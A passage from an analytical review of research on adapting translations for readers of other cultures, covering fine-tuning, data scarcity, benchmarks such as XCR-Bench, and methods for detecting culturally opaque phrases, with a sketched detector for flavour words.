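That reward should discourage lines like "be my cheese". It would not help with the raspberry, because the Chinese word for raspberry sounds native even to a reader who has never tasted one. The model that judges naturalness is a prompted copy of the one Google was training, so the two probably miss many of the same problems.

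*Index-Translate* (2026), a paper on another family of translation models, comes closer to cultural adaptation. Its training examples for memes include explanations and idiomatic paraphrases as well as adaptations. A model trained only on examples that substitute one reference for another would presumably learn to do so everywhere.

### Why the data are scarce

Translators produce huge numbers of parallel texts, but few people publish the same text adapted for several cultures. Liu and colleagues report that datasets of culture-specific concepts are often small because annotation is expensive, and that most are available only for testing. Researchers considered writing adapted texts from scratch too demanding for people, so for *Cultivar* (2026), a set of sentences localized for different places, they had a language model write the drafts and people correct them.

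Developers can have a larger model write the training data instead of people. Xiaohongshu did this with Gemini, and *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trains small models on role-played conversations written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This is cheaper, but the trained model inherits the gaps in the larger model's cultural knowledge.

Good training data must also allow for more than one right answer. Giulia, Sofia and Chiara are all suitable names for an Italian pupil, but a supervised example contains only one of them, and training on it makes the others less likely. If the data favour a name such as Priya, training could reduce the variety of names further. Rankings of several candidates help because more than one can count as good.

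People within a culture may disagree on the ranking. *CultureLLM* averages survey answers from Jordan and Iraq and trains its Arabic model on the result, which loses the views of Jordanians and Iraqis who differ from the average. Annotators in *CARE* agreed closely (0.84 or more out of 1), but only a handful of people per culture rated the answers. Students and professors preferred different translations of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, so a model trained on either group's preferences would disappoint the other.

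The number of culture pairs also makes fine-tuning difficult. With n cultures, there are n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, each with two directions. The 1,000 ranked expressions behind *TransMeme* cover one pair, so at the same rate 20 cultures would need 190,000 for slang alone. If a model could learn once what readers in each culture know and apply it to texts from anywhere, twenty sets of data might be enough. None of these studies tested a model on adapting texts for a culture missing from its training, so it is unclear whether this would work.

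### Neither necessary nor sufficient, so far

The evidence suggests that prompting can match fine-tuning for large models, at least on the texts tested, so they may not need fine-tuning. Gemini wrote the translations that the smaller models learned from, and Qwen3-Max came fairly close to the trained meme writer. These large models have had plenty of general training, but not the culture-aware training that the wine study called for. Fine-tuning makes much more sense for a small model that has to run cheaply.

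Fine-tuning hasn't proved sufficient either. After training on 2.4 million translations, the best Xiaohongshu model still failed on about one post in fourteen when translating in a single direction between two languages. The training also made its formal prose worse. These results are limited evidence of how well fine-tuning would work for other tasks, such as adapting novels for Nigeria.

A fairer test would start with one strong model and a varied set of texts. Two teams would each get a month and the same budget, one to write the best prompt it could and the other to fine-tune the model. Readers in the target cultures would compare the results without knowing which team produced them, and at least one of those cultures would be new to both teams.

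## Detecting descriptions that foreign readers will not understand

The wine study predicted that models would need fine-tuning and automatic detection of culturally opaque descriptors. A detector takes a text and some information about its reader, and marks the words or phrases that this reader will not understand or will misread, but doesn't rewrite them.

Whether a phrase is opaque depends on who is reading it. An Indian book reviewer who calls himself "a topper from engineering institute" means that he came top of his class. Readers in Delhi know the word, but a reader in Ohio may think of a mattress topper. A detector should therefore mark "topper" for the reader in Ohio but not for readers in Delhi.

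### Asking readers what they don't understand

In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to mark what they found difficult in English reviews from the book website Goodreads. Eight were from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States. The reviewed books came mainly from Ethiopia, India and the United States.

In a first trial, the researchers asked colleagues to mark whatever they didn't understand because of their culture. The colleagues found this hard, because they had to guess the writer's culture and then judge for everyone in their own. In the main study, the researchers instead asked readers to highlight anything difficult. GPT-4o then grouped the highlights that referred to the same thing and sorted them into cultural and non-cultural. Human checks suggested it sorted about 15% of them wrongly.

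About 33% of individual readings included a cultural difficulty, and 51% included no difficulty at all. At least one reader found a cultural difficulty in 83% of the reviews, but that figure makes the problem look more common than it is. Each review had about eleven readers, and one reader's difficulty was enough to count it. The researchers had also picked reviews in which an older model, GPT-3.5, had already found something unfamiliar.

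The next table gives the share of readings with a cultural difficulty. The first column of figures also includes some books from the United Arab Emirates.

| Readers from | Ethiopian books | Indian books | American books |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 23% | 34% | 48% |
| Mexico | 12% | 38% | 39% |
| United States | 22% | 41% | 33% |

Indians and Americans had more trouble with reviews of each other's books than with reviews of their own. But they still found something culturally difficult in about a third of the reviews of books from their own country. American readers, for instance, marked "a classic Heinlein female", which assumes that the reader knows the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. The figures for Ethiopian books are probably low because of who wrote the reviews. The columns show where a book comes from, and someone who reviews an Ethiopian novel in English on an American website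 may well not be Ethiopian.

This method finds only the difficulties that readers notice. Someone who thinks "topper" means a mattress believes she has understood the sentence, so she has no reason to highlight it. The study therefore gives good evidence about unknown words such as "raspberry", but much less about words such as "earthy", which Chinese readers recognize but misunderstand.

### Thirteen found, seven missed

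Saha and colleagues next tested whether GPT-4o could predict the readers' marks. They prompted it to act as a cultural mediator and described the reader as a well-educated lover of fiction or non-fiction who grew up in a city in India, Mexico or the United States. They asked it to list the items this reader might not understand, rate how familiar each one was, and explain each in 20 words.

The researchers scored the lists for precision and recall:

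precision = correctly marked spans / all marked spans

recall = correctly marked spans / all spans that should be marked

GPT-4o's earlier results amount to a precision of about 0.49 and a recall of about 0.65. If a text contains 20 spans that its readers find opaque, a recall of 0.65 means that GPT-4o finds 13 of them and misses 7. A precision of 0.49 means that those 13 are about half of the spans it marks, so it marks about 27 in total, including 14 false alarms.

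Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A detector can get perfect recall by marking every word, but its precision will then be very low. If it marks only its most confident guess, it may have perfect precision and almost no recall.

GPT-4o performed about the same for readers from all three countries. In MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture*, one of the researchers described this as "equally bad across cultures". Since the model did not do clearly better for American readers, Western bias is unlikely to be the main cause of its mistakes.

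Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. GPT-4o marked "topper" as a cultural item, which seems right, but when it sorted the readers' highlights, it classified the same word as a non-cultural difficulty, so the mark counted as an error. When the researchers pooled the readers from all three countries, 83% of the items GPT-4o had marked matched something that at least one person had found difficult. Many of its errors were therefore about who would have trouble with a phrase, or why. But the scoring accepted fairly loose matches between the model's phrases and the readers', which would make the results look better.

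### When readers of one country disagree

People from the same country hardly agreed on which spans were difficult. Saha and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.02 among Indians, 0.06 among Mexicans and 0 among Americans for difficulties of all kinds, and 0.14, 0.14 and 0.11 for cultural difficulties alone. Culture evidently explains only a little of what people fail to understand.

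This limits the score of any detector that knows only the reader's country, because it has to give every reader in that country the same list of phrases. Suppose one reader in Mumbai can't follow phrases 1 to 4 of a text and another can't follow phrases 4 to 7. No single list can have perfect precision and recall for both readers. If the detector marks all seven phrases, recall is perfect for both but precision is only 4/7, or 0.57. If it marks only phrase 4, precision is perfect for both but recall falls to 0.25.

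Saha and colleagues pooled the readers' marks to score GPT-4o, which avoids this problem but can miss phrases that many people would find hard to understand. Each review had only about four readers from each country. If a quarter of all Indians would find a phrase hard to understand, the chance that none of four Indian readers marks it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. In those cases, a detector's correct warning about the phrase would be counted as a false alarm.

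Some of the disagreement is noise, because some paid online participants highlight carelessly and GPT-4o made mistakes when it grouped their marks. But we would also expect Saha's readers to disagree because they were reporting on their own knowledge, and even two people from the same street may have read different books. The annotators of Chinese menus, who agreed almost perfectly, were judging whether a dish name contained a culture-specific item, which is a question about the name rather than about what they knew.

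Telling a model more about the reader should help if the model uses the information. The prompt stated whether the reader preferred fiction or non-fiction, but GPT-4o's lists for the two groups overlapped more than the groups' own marks did. Some of this difference is expected because a handful of readers won't have every difficulty that others in their group would have.

### Finding what is Western

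In a different test, *XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), models must find culture-specific items without being told who will read the text. The researchers collected 1,098 items from American and British culture, and language models wrote everyday sentences around them. In one example, a woman never takes off her wedding ring, "a symbol of the love and commitment she shares with her husband". The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025.

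In the identification task, the model saw the sentence and had to name the item specific to Western culture. In the prediction task, it saw the sentence with the item blanked out and had to fill the gap. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Identification, exact | Identification, partial credit | Prediction, exact | Prediction, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 60% | 47% | 82% |
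| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 60% | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 58% | 44% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 53% | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 | 45% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The exact score for identification is a form of recall. It counts the items that the model named word for word and ignores any extra phrases it marked. The partial score penalizes extra phrases and gives credit for similar spelling:

similarity = 1 − (letters to change / length of the longer phrase)

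If the correct answer is "wedding ring" and the model outputs "ring", eight of the twelve characters are missing, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. A human editor would probably accept the shorter answer. Llama's partial score is lower than its exact one, which suggests that it marked many phrases it shouldn't have.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are much better at predicting Western items than at identifying them. The partial scores point that way, but they aren't comparable, because identification answers get credit for similar spelling and prediction answers get credit for similar meaning, a more generous standard. On the exact scores, all eight models did worse at prediction. That comparison isn't fair either, because a gap often has several good answers. For example, "locket" might be as plausible as the original word in a sentence about something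 a woman never takes off.

The researchers argue that identification scores were low because the task requires explicit reasoning. To test this, they ran a newer DeepSeek model with reasoning turned off. It scored 52% on exact matches, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. But their partial scores were nearly the same (59.9% and 60.0%), so reasoning may have helped the model find more items without improving its marking overall.

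Models were worst at identifying etiquette, with partial scores of 38% to 49%, compared with 63% to 84% for stereotypes such as "helicopter parents". One of the etiquette items is the word "thanked", in a sentence about a man who thanks a stranger for holding a lift door. A reader anywhere would understand the sentence, even though the habit may well be more typical of some countries than others. A detector of phrases that foreign readers will not understand should therefore leave "thanked" unmarked, but *XCR-Bench* would count this as a failure.

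Other etiquette items matter more, such as a sentence that advises against asking about "someone's weight or appearance". A reader from a place where friends comment freely on each other's weight may not understand why. Models named only 19% to 33% of items of this kind exactly. The sentence uses ordinary words, so it is hard to tell from the vocabulary that it depends on a custom.

### When the difficult words are already marked

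The third task in *XCR-Bench* tags the culture-specific words, so the model doesn't have to detect them. It has to adapt them for Chinese, Arabic or Bengali readers, once in English and once in the readers' language. Two native speakers drafted adaptations for each culture, and an expert settled their disagreements.

The models' replacements didn't match the human ones well. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where 100 is a perfect match, the replacements in English versions averaged 35 for Chinese culture, 30 for Arabic and about 30 for Bengali. Those in the readers' own languages averaged 72, 66 and about 44. The researchers conclude that models adapt better in the target language, but they used a different scoring program for each language, which may explain some of the difference.

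These scores suggest that a model that detected every such description would still have trouble replacing them. We can't tell from the scores how many replacements were bad, because each sentence had only one human version to match and nobody asked readers whether the models' versions worked. Kabir and colleagues give the example of a family that plans a "long drive" to relax. A Bengali version could change this to rickshaw rides and street food, or keep the long drive, which many city families now enjoy. Kabir and colleagues consider both valid, but a model will score badly if it chooses a different one from the expert.

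The human versions also show how much there is still to decide after finding a phrase that needs changing. For a family decorating the house for Halloween, the Chinese version substitutes the Lantern Festival, the Bangladeshi version Eid-ul-Fitr, and the West Bengal version Durga Puja. None of these festivals involves dressing up as a ghost, so if the next sentence of a real story mentioned costumes, each replacement would require further changes.

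The researchers also tested for regional bias in Bengali, using separate human versions for Bangladesh and West Bengal. Models often replaced Christmas or Halloween with Puja, a Hindu festival, rather than Eid, although most Bengali speakers are Muslim and live in Bangladesh. Several models' replacements were significantly closer to the West Bengal versions, but only by 1 to 3 points out of 100. The maths study reported the opposite tendency, towards Bangladesh, but based this on the use of the word *taka*, which is doubtful evidence.

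Kabir and colleagues write that every significant difference favoured West Bengal, but they used a one-sided test, which could not have found a significant lean towards Bangladesh. The few differences towards Bangladesh were tiny, so the lean towards West Bengal is probably real, though small.

### Adding the missing background

Explaining a marked phrase is safer than replacing it, because the original stays in the text. Translators call it explicitation when they add background that the original readers already had. A French newspaper can write just "Dominique de Villepin", but an English translator may write "the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin".

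*Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation* (Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat, 2023) searched for such additions in about 80,000 pairs of matching Wikipedia sentences, in English and either French, Polish or Spanish. Software picked out candidates, and three translators judged each one. A majority accepted 227 candidates, about 0.3% of the sentence pairs. The translators' agreement was between 0.66 and 0.74, far higher than that of Saha's readers. They were judging what English speakers in general need to know, not what they themselves had failed to understand.

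To decide automatically which names need an explanation, Han and colleagues compared how prominent each name is in the two languages:

prominence in source language − prominence in target language > threshold

They measured a name's prominence in each language by the length of its Wikipedia page and the number of links to that page. They also checked whether Wikidata links the name directly to a country that speaks the source language, and left out names with pages in more than 250 languages because nearly everyone has heard of them. Suppose a Polish town scores 1.5 for prominence in Polish and −0.2 in English. The gap is 1.7, so with a threshold of 1 the software would add an explanation from Wikidata or Wikipedia.

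Translators rated these decisions 0.71 on average, where 1 means that the explanation was necessary and 0 that it wasn't. One of the unnecessary ones was "Warsaw, the capital of Poland". Other explanations used references that needed explaining too. The software described the town of Sejny as an "urban gmina", a Polish administrative term, and explained Émile Zola's *J'accuse...!* by mentioning the Dreyfus affair. The method also works only for names, so it would miss the year 1800, which a French reader associates with the aftermath of the Revolution but an English reader may not.

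Han and colleagues tested whether the additions were useful by inserting them into quiz questions, which a language model then answered. The additions helped the model more in English than in Polish or Spanish, as expected if they supply information that English speakers lack. On the Spanish questions, the model answered sooner with the additions but did not get more answers right by the end. Phrases of a few words worked better than footnotes of several sentences. The researchers suggest repeating the test with people, since a language model is a poor substitute for a foreign reader.

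A prompt can also explain a culture-specific item to the model instead of the reader. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, collected nearly 7,000 such items in the CAMT dataset and tested this with GPT-3.5. One sentence to be translated into Chinese mentions polenta, the Italian dish of boiled cornmeal. When the prompt gave the dictionary translation, which imitates the sound of the Italian word in Chinese characters, GPT-3.5 copied it. Given an explanation of the dish instead, it wrote "cheese corn porridge" in Chinese, which a Chinese reader can picture.

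For items with no established Chinese translation, GPT-4o judged GPT-3.5's version easier to understand than the reference translation 31.7% of the time. This rose to 41.3% when the prompt included an explanation from Wikipedia, and to 36.5% when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanation itself. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with a native speaker's on a sample of 200 translations. GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, and a current model is less likely to need an explanation of a term like polenta, but it may still need a prompt to use the information it learned in training.

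Yao and colleagues told the model which words to explain, so the results show the value of an explanation once something other than the model has identified the words that need one.

### An assistant that learns from its reader

MBZUAI's *Culturally Yours* (2025) describes a reading assistant that three of the researchers behind the Goodreads study helped to build. A reader enters some details about herself and the address of a web page. GPT-4o then highlights phrases she may not know, marks them as "unfamiliar" or "somewhat familiar", and explains them. The assistant doesn't change the page's text, so a false alarm only distracts her for a moment.

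The reader can also correct the tool by removing or adding highlights, which deals with the disagreement among readers more directly than a better prompt could. The tool first guesses what she will not understand from her country, and her corrections gradually replace that guess. The designers tried three ways of learning from the corrections: using them as they were, interpreting them through a fixed set of cultural categories, and combining the two. The fixed categories worked best in a small trial, perhaps because they let the tool generalize, since a reader who removes the highlight from one Emirati dish may know others too.

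In the trial, thirteen people from eight countries read articles about American elections and traditional Emirati food. Most said the tool was helpful and seemed to adapt to them. The trial collected opinions, which can't show whether people understood the articles better than they would have without the tool.

A system could also ask the reader questions before it marks anything. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues that developers can't solve the problem by teaching models about one culture after another. A culture can be as small as the dog lovers of Albuquerque, and its habits change, so there will always be readers whose culture the model doesn't know. The paper calls for systems that recognize when customs are likely to vary, state what they don't know about the reader, and find it out with few questions.

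To do this, a model has to be less certain when it lacks relevant information. The paper uses the question of which side of the road people drive on. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, so the correct answer has an entropy of 0.92 bits if nobody names a country, and 0 if somebody does. A model that understands this should become more certain once it knows the country:

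change = entropy without a country − entropy with a country

The researchers tested a small Llama model from 2024 on 25 questions of this kind, with five countries. Naming the country should have made the model more certain every time, but it did so for only 48% of the questions for India and the United States, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. This was a demonstration with one model, and the measure uses only the first word of the answer. But if a model is no less certain when the reader is unknown, its certainty can't indicate when it needs to ask.

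### Offensive and biased wording

Readers can also object to a phrase they understand. *Assessing LLMs for Culturally Sensitive Communication in European Portuguese* (Vieira, Amaro and Nixon, 2026) tested whether models can find insults, stereotypes, slanted framing and similar problems in Portuguese. The readers and writers share a language, and the sentences may contain no unfamiliar words. Half of the 60 test sentences had a problem, and the rest were neutral.

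In 92% of cases, the best of three small open models correctly judged whether a sentence was problematic. The models were much less reliable at identifying which words caused the problem. Two found about 70% of the relevant words, and the third did poorly. All three chose the same type of problem as the researchers only 1% to 8% of the time. Three linguists also disagreed with the reference labels for problem type more often than they agreed.

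The best model and the linguists probably did about equally well, although Vieira and colleagues report that the model beat the linguists, who scored 80%. That score is inconsistent with the other reported figures. The linguists reportedly found 80% of the problems and raised no false alarms, so they would have judged 54 of the 60 sentences correctly, or 90%. The 80% was probably calculated from only the 30 problematic sentences.

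Each sentence is either neutral or problematic, so guessing would score 50% on this test. Finding the exact words is closer to what an adapter needs, and the results on that task resemble GPT-4o's on the book reviews. The researchers recommend using such models to flag sentences for a person to check, and plan to make every suggested rewording optional.

A tool like this might catch the literal Chinese translation of "earthy", which sounds uncouth, but it probably wouldn't mark "raspberry", which is inoffensive.

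### A sketch of a detector for flavour words

The detector below is only a sketch. It applies Han and colleagues' comparison of prominence to flavours instead of names. Its numbers are invented, except those from the survey of Chinese consumers described earlier.

The first step is to count how often each flavour word appears in recent food writing in both languages:

gap = log₂(frequency in English / frequency in Chinese)

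Suppose "raspberry" appears 16 times per million words in English and once per million in Chinese. The gap is log₂(16/1), or 4. If "strawberry" appears 16 times per million in both, its gap is 0. When a fruit is mentioned much less often in Chinese than in English, that is evidence that it is unfamiliar to Chinese readers.

The second step converts the gap into the probability that a reader doesn't know the flavour:

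p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × gap))

A developer could fit the constants a and b to the Chinese consumers' answers. With a = −2 and b = 0.6, p is 0.60 for raspberry, close to the survey's 62%, and 0.12 for strawberry. The formula would then estimate p for the many flavour words that no survey has covered.

The last step is to decide which words to mark. This depends on what happens to them next. Let M be the cost of missing an opaque word and F the cost of a false alarm. Marking a word is worthwhile if

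p > F / (F + M)

If the software only adds an optional note, a false alarm is a small nuisance. With F = 1 and M = 4, it should mark every word with p above 0.2, including raspberry. If it replaces the word automatically, a false alarm damages a review that was fine. With F = 12 and M unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.75, so the software should leave raspberry alone. The same detector could therefore be used to explain raspberry to Chinese readers, while a human editor decides whether to replace it.

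Raspberry has at least two common names in Chinese, so a program that counted only one would exaggerate the gap. Familiar smells can also be rare in writing. Most people know the smell of a wet dog, for example, but few food writers mention it. The counts would also need regular updating because foods can become more familiar, as blueberries have in China.

A frequency check would also miss "earthy", because Chinese writers mention soil often enough. To catch words like this, the detector would need a second score for how pleasant a description sounds. Drinkers in both countries could rate each description, with the Chinese group reading a literal translation, and the software would mark any word whose ratings differed widely between the two groups. Each pair of languages would need new ratings, but the list of common tasting terms is short enough to make collecting them practical.

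### Detection as a remedy

The best argument for a separate detection step comes from the wine study. GPT-4o hardly changed the flavours when the prompt only mentioned a Chinese consumer, but changed many when it first had to list the unfamiliar ones. A detector would also confine the changes to the words that need them, which a steering vector can't do. It can run while the model is in use, so it could help even people without access to the model's weights.

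Marking phrases doesn't help when the difficulty runs through the whole text. The translated email to the Japanese supervisor was direct throughout, and the sender would learn very little from a detector that underlined all of it. Detection also can't supply an equivalent that doesn't exist. The tasters in Ningxia knew which aromas were unfamiliar but still found no acceptable substitute for clove.

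Both objections are weaker when the software adds an explanation instead of changing the text. A note can describe clove without replacing it, or warn that the tone of an email may seem blunt. With GPT-4o's accuracy, the reader of a text with 20 opaque phrases would get about 27 notes, half of them unnecessary. That might be tolerable in a long article but very annoying on a wine label.

Stronger models will probably recognize more culture-specific items than GPT-4o and the other models tested here, which were released in 2025 or earlier. But they can't do much about the disagreement between readers unless they know more about each reader. A wine shop's website could learn more about a customer with a single question, such as which of ten fruits they have tasted.
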